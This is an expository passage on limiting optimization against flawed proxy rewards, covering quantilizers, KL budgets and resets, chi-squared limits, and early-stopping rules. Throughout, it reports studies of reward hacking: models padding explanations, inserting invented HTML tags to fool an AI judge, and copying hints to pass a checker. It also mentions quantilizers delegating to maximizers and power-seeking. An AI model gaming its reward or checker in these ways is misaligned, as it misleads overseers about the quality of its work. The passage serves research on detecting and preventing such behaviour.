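The guarantee assumes that actions have hidden harms but no hidden benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out what happens when this assumption fails. There, the true reward is the proxy reward plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. People demonstrate the task, and the hidden part of the reward for their actions averages at least −k.

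If there is a limit to how good the hidden part of the true reward can be but none to how bad, quantilizing with a suitable q gives the best guaranteed true reward, though that q may be 1, which is imitation. With k = 0.01, moving from imitation to q = 0.1 raises the possible hidden loss from 0.01 to 0.10, so the top tenth of demonstrations must beat the average by more than 0.09 in proxy reward to be worth the risk.

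If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits aren't, either imitating or maximizing gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. The demonstrators' average may look acceptable only because a few of their actions do great good that the proxy doesn't measure. A quantilizer can discard those actions and keep the harmful ones they offset. It could then cause as much hidden harm as a maximizer while earning less proxy reward. If hidden harm and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

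Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games by training them to imitate only the highest-scoring human attempts. In Mountain Car, the player has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary score, and Carey subtracted points from the true reward for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

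Reinforcement learning agents gamed the proxy in all three games and got less true reward than the quantilizers. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating all the human attempts, but larger values of q helped little. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizing would work best. However, the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were approximations that a neural network learned from limited data. With q = 0.1, the network had only 38 of the 380 pinball games to learn from.

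AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong looked at how the choice of q can go wrong when the plans with the highest proxy rewards also do the most hidden harm. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans. The two with the highest proxy rewards exploit errors in the proxy, the next 48 are really good, and the rest are mediocre. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer usually picks a mediocre plan. With q = 0.05, it picks a good one 96% of the time, and with q = 0.002, it always picks an exploit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a related result called Goldilocks' Law. A sufficiently constrained agent can do better with a flawed proxy than without one, while a sufficiently capable agent does worse.

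Suppose an improved proxy removes one of the two exploits, and a good plan takes its place. Keeping q at 0.05 then reduces the chance of an exploit from 4% to 2%. Cutting q to 0.025 raises it back to 4%, and the only benefit is that the good plans left to choose from are the best 24 instead of all 49.

In Armstrong's worst case, every plan with a high proxy reward also does serious harm that the proxy misses. No useful value of q will help, so the developer needs a different proxy. Armstrong also suggested making safe plans easy to find. A developer could ask for one paperclip, give no extra reward for more, and leave suitable machinery within reach. Many harmless plans would then score about as well as any plan can, and a random choice among the best would probably be harmless.

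### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee only compares the quantilizer with the trusted distribution. If people doing a job cause a disaster once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in 1,000. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, notes that quantilizing lets a developer trust a class of actions without trusting each one, but leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from.

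A developer would probably have to learn the distribution from data, and a learned model of human behavior might give a small probability to something no person would do. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could make that action a thousand times as likely. Treating all possible plans as equally likely would be worse, because most of them are unlike anything a person would try. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with this uniform distribution in its analysis of power-seeking.

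Risk also builds up over repeated decisions. A trader who buys more of a certain stock on one day in ten, chosen independently, has about a one-in-a-million chance of buying on six given days in a row. If buying is the top tenth of the trader's options each day, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 buys every day. Each choice becomes at most ten times as likely, but the six-day streak becomes a million times as likely, and enough buying could distort the market. Even when the costs of separate decisions only add up, 1,000 decisions with a bound of 0.10 each allow a total expected cost of up to 100.

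The developer can instead rank whole plans. The factor of ten then applies to the entire streak, so the streak could happen at most once in 100,000 times. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and an agent has to react to events as it acts. Gillen suggested choosing the plan one action at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier actions and together reproduce the distribution for whole plans. In the trading example, the system would become less likely to buy as the streak went on. This preserves the guarantee if the system can calculate those probabilities accurately, which is hard for complicated plans.

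A quantilizer might also build a maximizer and leave the work to it. Critics made this objection to satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option that is good enough, because building a maximizer is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replied that a quantilizer would avoid this if the trusted distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. Under the guarantee, if people would build a dangerous maximizer once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. The reply is weaker for a quantilizer that imitates software engineers, who routinely write optimization programs. Gillen regarded the problem as unsolved and suggested penalizing plans that gain much more power than the developer expects.

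### Caution, mentors and aspirations

Recent work on language models pursues the same aim with other methods. KL-regularized training resembles quantilizing but shifts probability toward high-reward replies gradually, without a cutoff. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that looks unlike the model's typical ones, on the assumption that the reward model is reliable only on typical replies. The penalty can prevent the selection of unusual replies that exploit the reward model, but any it misses can still be selected, and the only remaining protection against those is the limit on n.

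*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that usually optimizes but hands control to a trusted mentor when its estimate of future reward falls too low. If the agent is set to be cautious enough, its optimizing part will never be the first to do anything that fits a given simple description, such as completing a catastrophic sequence of actions. This is a stronger guarantee than a quantilizer's, which only limits how often such actions occur. But it requires mentors who never cause the catastrophe themselves, while the quantilizer's bound is still useful if the people it imitates occasionally do.

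In the SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads, the user gives the agent an aspiration, a range of acceptable results, instead of a reward for ranking actions (*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*). *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Before each action, the agent works out which average results it can still reach. It then chooses among several actions, with probabilities that keep the average within the acceptable range, and adjusts its target for the remaining steps.

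Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm always meets a feasible aspiration, provided the agent has a correct model of a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. Usually many policies meet the aspiration, so the agent can favor those with more cautious actions. A quantilizer relies on its trusted distribution for caution. An aspiration also makes it natural to keep the limit fixed as the agent improves, because someone who wanted ten pieces of fruit still wants ten after the agent gets better at counting them.

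However, the proof covers only average results. An agent that can buy either six or fourteen pieces satisfies an aspiration of ten by choosing each half the time, but it never buys exactly ten. The agent might also get someone else to maximize on its behalf, which *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* treats as outside the project's scope. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an intern working with Heitzig trained agents to aim for a set amount of reward. The promising early results came from multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with uncertain payoffs.

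## KL budgets: limiting how far training moves a model

Quantilizers work on a fixed distribution and don't need to retrain the model. Developers who do retrain it usually restrain it by charging for distance from the reference policy. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

average proxy reward − β · KL

where β is a coefficient the developer chooses. A KL budget limits the distance itself. The developer picks a number of nats, K, and maximizes

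average proxy reward, subject to KL ≤ K

The KL penalty works like a tax on pollution, and the KL budget works like a quota. If a factory's product becomes more valuable, its owner may choose to pollute more and pay the extra tax, but a quota would still limit pollution to the same amount.

### The policy that solves both problems

Let π₀(y) be the probability of reply y under the reference policy and R(y) its proxy reward. The best policy under the penalty is

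π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in score makes a reply e² = 7.4 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before training.

To see why this policy is best, take logarithms, which gives R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the penalized objective for any policy π leaves

β·log Z − β · (KL divergence of π from π*)

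The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* does better than every other policy.

The budgeted problem has a solution of the same form, with β set so that the divergence equals K. For a given reward model and reference policy, a developer can therefore get the same result with either method. The results differ if the reward model changes while β and K stay fixed.

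### Why an unchanged penalty can raise the limit

Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Multiplying that curve by e^(R/β) gives another bell curve with the same spread and a mean s²/β higher. The divergence between two such curves is the squared gap between their means divided by 2s², so

KL = s²/(2β²)

If a company retrains its reward model and s rises from 1.0 to 1.5 while β stays at 0.5, the KL more than doubles. The last column shows the n at which best-of-n sampling reaches the same KL.

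| Illustrative case | s | β | KL | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 nats | 19 |
| New reward model, same penalty | 1.5 | 0.50 | 4.5 nats | 244 |
| New reward model, same budget | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.0 nats | 19 |

Holding the limit means raising β to 0.75. In general, β has to equal s/√(2K).

A better reward model may well have a larger s, because separating good replies from bad ones more reliably can justify wider gaps between their scores. Under the standard preference formula, a one-point gap implies 73% confidence that the higher-scoring reply is better, and a two-point gap implies 88%. Unless the training algorithm rescales the scores, a company that reruns its old training script with a better reward model may raise the limit without intending to.

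Training runs often end before they reach π*, so the formula describes the policy a run is moving toward, which may differ from the one it produces. To enforce a budget, the developer has to measure KL during the run and, as it approaches K, either increase β or stop training.

With a pass/fail reward, a fixed penalty coefficient β caps KL. Moya and colleagues derived the cap for idealized training that starts at the reference policy and never lowers the penalized objective. If the model passes with probability p₀ at the start and p later, then p − β·KL is at least p₀. Because p can't exceed 1, KL is at most (1 − p₀)/β. With p₀ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the cap is 6 nats. If a stricter checker lowers the starting pass rate to 0.3, the cap rises to 7 nats, a much smaller change than in the bell-curve example.

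### Resets and the running total

In long runs, the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward and progress stops. One remedy is a reference reset, in which the developer makes the current model the new reference policy and continues training. The measured KL then restarts from zero.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that resets change the solution in the same way as weakening the penalty. The first round of training multiplies the original probabilities by e^(R/β), and each later round starts from the previous result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds, with k − 1 resets between them, the original probabilities have been multiplied by e^(kR/β), the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/k.

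The total distance grows faster than the number of rounds. In the bell-curve example, each round raises the mean score by the same amount, and KL is proportional to the square of the total rise. Four rounds of 2 nats each therefore take the model 32 nats from where it began. A developer who wants to hold a budget across resets, or across successive reward models, has to measure KL from the original model.

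Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.06 without resets. After 1,200 steps, roughly when they should match in theory, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward.

The researchers then compared resets with the best fixed penalty they found. The gold model ranked the 1-billion-parameter model's summary above a reference summary 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. Resets also improved two of the three other models tested, and the third did equally well either way. Weakening the penalty on a schedule that imitated resets helped, but not as much.

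Their explanation is that late in each round, after the proxy reward has stopped rising, training settles where small changes to the model hardly affect its score. In these flat regions, the proxy also predicted the gold model's preferences better. So two runs can reach the same proxy reward by different routes and differ in true reward. The proof assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, but the measurements came from language models. A developer can use resets for this benefit and still stop when the distance from the original model reaches K.

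In *LoGRA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure KL afresh at every update. Their method, designed mainly to save memory, predicts how much each proposed update would change the model's next-token probabilities. KL grows with the square of the step size, so the method halves an update that would use four times the KL budget. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several budgets and averaged its accuracy on a standard test between steps 700 and 800.

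| KL budget per update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.30% |
| Large (0.0015 nats per token) | 63.43% |
| Small (0.00015 nats per token) | 71.03% |
| Shrinking (0.0002 to 0.00002 nats per token) | 71.47% |

Each figure averages only two runs. In the paper's main experiments, runs with the same settings typically differed by about a percentage point, so only the drop under the large budget is clearly bigger than that variation. The budgets look tiny because they apply to single tokens. With replies of about 976 tokens, the large budget allows roughly 1.5 nats per reply at each update, about as far as best-of-10 moves a model in total. The small budget allows about 0.13 nats per reply at each update.

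This is fair evidence that large updates can damage training, but it is weak evidence about reward hacking because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on problems with known answers and did not limit the total distance the model moved over 800 updates.

### Whether a penalty prevents reward hacking

In one set of reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. A stronger penalty made the run level off sooner, much as stopping it early would have. At any given KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The researchers warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings, and Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with resets suggest it doesn't hold for every training method.

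A later experiment was more discouraging, with similar reward hacking at every KL penalty tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). In Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter model learned from a 14-billion-parameter AI judge that scored its replies from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. A 120-billion-parameter judge provided the gold scores.

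This is stronger evidence against relying on the coefficient than against budgets. The training algorithm divides each score by the spread of scores among replies to the same prompt, so s is about 1. With β = 0.1, the bell-curve formula gives an eventual KL of 50 nats. The true figure would be lower, because scores that stop at 9 can't follow a bell curve that far. But even the strongest penalty probably left the model plenty of room to exploit the judge. A budget of 5 nats might have turned out differently, but the sweep doesn't test one.

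Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics using a small AI judge that saw the correct answers. Without a KL penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9%. In a smaller model, the researchers saw hacked answers full of extra brackets and invented HTML tags that confused the judge. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the larger model reached 55.5% correct.

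When a rule that checked the answer replaced the judge, the same penalty did not help. The larger model scored 72.4% with the penalty and 72.9% without it, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model did clearly worse with it, scoring 44.2% instead of 52.1%. These results suggest why some developers have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. A penalty is most useful when the proxy is easy to exploit. As the proxy becomes more reliable, the penalty prevents less hacking and lowers performance more, so a developer who improves the reward will be tempted to remove it.

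Ackermann and colleagues propose an alternative, gradient regularization, which pushes training directly toward the flat regions described above without limiting how far the model moves. It got 67.8% with the judge and 75.7% with the rule. They caution that a proxy could have a region that is both flat and wrong, in which case their method might encourage reward hacking.

The two studies of AI judges used similar values of β on different tasks and got opposite results, so a developer can't tell from β alone how much protection a penalty gives.

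### Distance and direction

Even a strictly enforced budget does not control the direction in which the model moves. Moya and colleagues give a bound for hacks, meaning wrong answers that pass the check. If the model has moved K nats from the reference policy, the probability of a hack differs from its value under that policy by at most √(K/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and reaches 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so the bound rules out nothing at 2 nats or more.

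In one experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker read only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failing answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

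They then repeated the training, this time auditing passing answers to find incorrect ones and steering the model away from those errors. With every passing answer audited, 97.2% of answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when a quarter were audited.

If the model started with the proportions of correct answers, hacks and failures it was shown, it would move almost equally far to reach 97% hacks or 97% correct answers. Each shift is about 1 nat when KL is measured over only those three categories. Any KL budget tight enough to rule out the first would also rule out the second.

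Moya and colleagues proved a general version of this. They swap the labels on the answers that pass the checker, so that every correct answer counts as a hack and every hack as correct. The swap changes neither which answers pass nor the distance from the reference policy, so training proceeds identically. Training that makes hacks rarer under one labeling therefore makes correct answers rarer under the other. No penalty based only on the checker's verdicts and the reference policy can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct answers. The same proof covers gradient regularization. A penalty may still work well on a particular task.

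### Rare replies and imperfect reference policies

The heavy-tail result that Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* holds because rare behavior adds little to the KL divergence. Moving a small fraction ε of replies onto something that has probability p under the reference policy adds about ε·log(ε/p) nats. When scores follow a bell curve, extreme scores are so improbable that moving replies onto them adds too much KL for the gain in average score. Raising the average by 10 standard deviations, for example, takes 50 nats.

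Now suppose that the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and that these extreme scores are errors. One reply in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that gives such replies 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average and moves only 0.15 nats. Replies that score above a million have a probability of one in 10¹⁸. A model that gives these once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points on average, but moves only 0.0003 nats. With even rarer, higher-scoring replies, it can get the same gain with as little KL as desired. If the rare replies are harmful enough, the true reward falls.

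A judge that scores from 0 to 9 can't be exploited this way, because no reply can add more than 9 points. A model can still hack the judge, as Liu and colleagues' experiment shows, but it has to do so in many replies to raise its average score much.

A KL limit also depends on the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) review earlier work in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and note that KL penalties can produce good language models from flawed rewards if the reference policy is good enough. Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that a policy trained to imitate people may not be good enough, even if it imitates them well in familiar situations.

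A quantilizer's trusted distribution has the same weakness. If the reference policy were an exact copy of trusted people, any finite KL budget would rule out anything they would never do. A learned imitation gives such behavior some probability, especially in situations that people have never faced. If that probability is 1%, starting the behavior adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of KL divergence. Once the behavior is under way, a model trained to continue patterns will predict more of it, so continuing adds almost nothing. The total could be well under the 10 nats that OpenAI's researchers typically reached before the true objective declined.

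### Limits that charge more for rare behavior

One way to answer these objections is to keep the limit but measure distance differently. Both KL and chi-squared divergence (χ²) use the ratio of a reply's probability after training to its probability before. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's replies, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If training makes a one-in-a-billion reply a million times more likely, KL barely changes, but χ² rises by about 1,000.

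Chi-squared also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on bell curves. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error over the reference policy's replies. Training changes the average error by the average, over those same replies, of the error times (ratio − 1), where the ratio is how many times likelier training has made each reply. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two factors' typical sizes, so

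increase in average error ≤ σ · √χ²

For best-of-n, χ² is roughly n/2 when n is large, so the worst-case bound in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* grows with the square root of n.

A comparison with quantilizers shows what a developer gives up. Each of the three limits in the table is just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and scores are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Limit | Highest average proxy reward, in standard deviations | How common a one-in-a-billion reply could become |
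|---|---|---|
| KL at most 2.30 nats | 2.15 | 1 in 8 |
| χ² at most 9 | 1.87 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No reply more than 10 times as likely | 1.75 | 1 in 100 million |

Replacing the KL limit with the χ² limit reduces the proxy reward by 13% and makes the worst case more than a thousand times less likely. A cap on each reply reduces the reward slightly more and is far stricter still. The last column shows how common a rare reply could become under each limit, but it would become that common only if the proxy scored it very highly.

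Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used χ² limits in this way for proxies that correlate with the true reward. Let r be the correlation over the reference policy's behavior, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an unrelated error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Applying the inequality above to that error gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

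Suppose r = 0.8 and the developer limits χ² to 1. With bell-curve scores, the proxy gain can be as high as 0.94. Errors could account for up to 0.60 of this, and the guaranteed true gain is 0.43. If the developer improves the proxy until r = 0.9 and keeps the limit at 1, errors can account for at most 0.44, and the guaranteed gain rises to 0.56. If the developer also raises the limit to 1.89, errors can again account for up to 0.60, and the guaranteed gain is 0.67. Keeping the limit at 1 therefore gives a little over half of the improvement in guaranteed gain that raising it would give, and it reduces the amount that errors can contribute by about a quarter.

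For agents that take many actions, the developer also has to decide whether to measure KL divergence per decision or over the whole sequence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of vehicles rewarded for high average speed that block highway on-ramps. Suppose that at the start of an hour, a car stops across a ramp, which the reference driver would do one time in 1,000. It then stays there, as the reference driver would after stopping. The decision to stop adds 6.9 nats. If the car makes 3,600 decisions in the hour, the average is only 0.002 nats per decision, which makes the blockage look harmless.

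Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, the share of time an agent spends in each situation. The reference driver is stopped across ramps about a thousandth of the time and the car is stopped there nearly all the time, so the KL between their occupancy measures is about 6.9 nats. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the choice of divergence can improve an agent's performance.

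Chi-squared (χ²) is safer than KL because it is more sensitive to rare replies that training has made much more likely, but this also makes it harder to measure. A reply that the trained model gives once in 1,000 times can add 1,000 to χ², but a sample of 200 replies would miss it about four times in five. The estimate would then be far too low, and the developer could overlook a rare and extreme behavior that the model had learned. A developer with a χ² budget needs much larger samples, or a method like quantilizing that by construction limits how much more likely any reply can be under the new model than under the original.

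## Early stopping and caps on the number of candidates

A developer can also limit optimization without measuring a divergence, by ending training at a chosen point or by capping the number of candidates in best-of-n. Both are easy to do, but choosing when to stop is hard. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when training has to stop to keep the true reward from ever falling.

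### A stopping rule based on angles

Their theory treats an agent's behavior as a point in space. Each coordinate is how often the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation, with later actions counting for less. The average reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, like north on a map, and an agent earns more by moving further in that direction. The angle θ between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree, and it is zero if they rank all behaviors in the same order.

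The agent's possible behaviors fill a solid with flat faces. Its behavior can't keep moving in one direction, because the agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time and has to reach a situation before it can act there.

Suppose someone walks north across a fenced field when the right direction is up to 30° to either side of north. In the open, walking north always brings progress. At a fence, the walker turns and follows it in whichever direction still leads north. If the fence runs 50° east of north and the right direction is 30° west of north, the two are 80° apart, and the walker still makes a little progress. If the fence runs 70° east of north instead, they are 100° apart, and the walker loses progress.

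The true reward can therefore fall once training moves at more than 90° − θ to the proxy. A developer can work out the angle of movement from the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, which equals the proxy's size (the length of its arrow) times the cosine of that angle. Since cos(90° − θ) = sin θ, the rule is to stop before the first step for which

proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy

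With θ = 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of distance drops below half the proxy's size. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Karwowski and colleagues proved that if training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so once it drops below the threshold, it stays there. Stopping then gives the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the training path.

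### What the guarantee costs

The researchers tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. This gave 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them without the rule, and never fell with it.

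But the rule also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. These losses are for one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar figures.

| Environment | Average true reward lost by stopping | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions between situations | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

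In some runs, stopping increased the true reward because unlimited training would have greatly reduced it. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the runs in which the true reward would have fallen without stopping. On that line, stopping reduced the true reward by about 39% when the fall would have been negligible, and made no difference when the fall would have been about a fifth of the full range of true reward. The runs are widely scattered around the line (R² = 0.23), but it suggests that the rule increases the true reward only where overoptimization would be severe. The researchers recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

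Karwowski and colleagues had also built both rewards themselves, so they could give the rule the exact angle θ between them. A developer would have to estimate θ, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of behavior, and would also have to estimate the action frequencies from samples, which the researchers warn may be expensive and noisy. For a large language model, the rule is therefore more useful as a way to think about when to stop than as a procedure to run.

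### When the proxy improves

If a developer improves the proxy and the estimated angle θ falls from 30° to 20°, the threshold, sin θ, falls from 0.50 to 0.34. Training then runs longer because it can move at up to 70° to the proxy, instead of 60°.

If a stretch of training moves at 65° to the proxy, the 30° rule stops before it and the 20° rule allows it. If the angle between the rewards is at most 20°, the true reward rises by between 0.09 and 0.71 per unit of distance (taking the true reward's size as 1), so a developer who keeps the 30° rule gives up a guaranteed gain. If the angle is still 30°, the true reward could do anything from falling by 0.09 to rising by 0.82 per unit of distance.

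Keeping the 30° rule thus leaves a 10° margin for error in the estimate. Even when the estimate is wrong by that much, most possible results are gains, so a developer who cares only about average reward would raise the limit. The margin matters more to a developer who can't accept any fall in reward, or who suspects that the new proxy has faults the estimate missed.

If the developer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds. Say the developer uses 20° when the real angle is 40°. The true reward can then fall whenever training moves at more than 50° to the proxy, but the rule allows movement at up to 70°. A run that never goes beyond 70° will continue to the proxy's maximum, as it would have without a rule. Overestimating θ only makes training stop too soon.

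In the experiments, closer proxies tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.34). So a developer who knows only that the proxy has improved can't tell how much longer training can safely run.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe a way to keep raising the limit without letting the true reward fall. The developer trains to the stopping point, obtains a better proxy with a smaller θ, trains to the new stopping point, and repeats. They prove that if θ shrinks toward zero and the developer never underestimates it, this procedure ends with the best possible behavior under the true reward. But the procedure uses every improvement in the proxy to optimize further, and a single underestimate breaks the guarantee.

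### Signals for stopping a training run

For language models, the simplest rule is a fixed number of steps. DeepSeek, for example, used a learned preference reward only in the last 400 steps of one training stage for its R1 model. A step limit is a poor way to find the peak because it doesn't depend on anything that happens during the run. It is still useful for keeping optimization within a chosen limit, since it stays fixed until someone decides to change it.

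A developer might instead stop when the proxy reward levels off. Wahi warns that the true reward may start to fall well before then, and gives an example with five possible outputs. The proxy gives its two highest scores to poor outputs that together make up only 4% of what the system normally produces. The best-of-n formula gives the following averages for this example.

| Candidates, n | Proxy reward | True reward |
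|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The true reward peaks at n = 8. The proxy levels off only after about n = 100, where the true reward is already lower than with no selection.

The training reward can also plateau while the model still has plenty to learn. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. They scored the explanations with a program that could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered. In one run, the training reward depended only on whether the explanation named the right decision. It reached its maximum almost at once, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The program's score ended at 0.714, close to its initial 0.731. Training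 on that score instead raised it to 0.871 on average.

Another reward in the same experiments did not penalize citing irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case listing eight features when only three mattered. The proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

Some rules stop a run when its training reward falls. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) end trial runs when this happens or when KL grows too quickly, to save computation. A falling training reward can reveal a failed run, but it won't reveal overoptimization, because the training reward keeps rising in that case.

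A more direct approach is to check the model regularly with a second evaluator that supplies no training reward. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three stopping rules on a simulated computing cluster. Quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell in 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, and it kept improving in the rest.

| Rule | Overoptimized runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
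|---|---|---|
| Stop at 65% of the planned training | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two consecutive falls in the second evaluator's score | 99.3% | 1.5% |

These results overstate how well the second evaluator works, because in the simulation it measured true quality directly, with only a little random noise. When the researchers added much more noise, the third rule caught 69.6% of the overoptimized runs and stopped 14.0% of the healthy ones. They have not yet tested it on records of real training.

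Real training runs support using a second evaluator. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. An AI verifier checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and a panel of three stronger models periodically applied the same rubrics. The training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in all four main runs, so anyone watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop early. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with a weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with a strong verifier was still improving at the end.

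A developer who used the benchmark to decide when to stop would therefore have trained for longer after switching to the better verifier, raising the limit without separately deciding to. A developer who kept the 200-step limit would have missed the later improvement.

Waiting for the second score to fall also leaves no safety margin, because the developer ends up with the checkpoint at the peak. The developer can keep a margin by releasing a slightly earlier checkpoint, which may reduce true reward only slightly.

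Early stopping can also work better than a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that, in comparisons judged by GPT-4, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did better when the researchers used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training than when they used a KL penalty.

### Keeping the second evaluator independent

When a developer uses a second evaluator to choose when to stop, the evaluator's scores become part of the optimization. Suppose a run produces 20 equally good checkpoints, and the evaluator's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be 3.7 points too high on average. If the developer repeats the run with 20 different settings and picks the highest-scoring of all 400 equally good checkpoints, that score will be about 6 points too high on average.

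Choosing the checkpoint with the highest evaluator score is best-of-n selection applied to checkpoints instead of replies. It favors checkpoints that scored well by chance and those that benefit from a consistent bias in the evaluator, such as a preference for long answers. Choosing among a few checkpoints applies much less optimization pressure than training on the evaluator directly, but the pressure accumulates as the developer makes more decisions based on its scores. Wahi therefore suggests keeping a final set of tests that is not used during development.

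Wahi also distinguishes new questions from new evaluators. If the same judge marks the answers to new questions, the developer can find out whether the system has memorized the old ones, but may miss a shortcut that fools the judge on every question. A different judge can expose that shortcut unless it fools both judges.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and checking whether the two scores diverge. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all of its scores equally, so it can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. Divergence is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but agreement is weaker evidence of safety because a model that exploits a flaw shared by both judges will raise both scores.

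Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a model was trained with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubrics preferred it to the original model, but judges who didn't use them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A developer who relied only on judges with rubrics would have seen no reason to stop training.

The same researchers tested a signal that needs no second evaluator. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less likely the model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The signal probably can't reveal a fault in the rubric, though, because the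 rubric also guides the answers used for comparison.

### Capping or softening best-of-n

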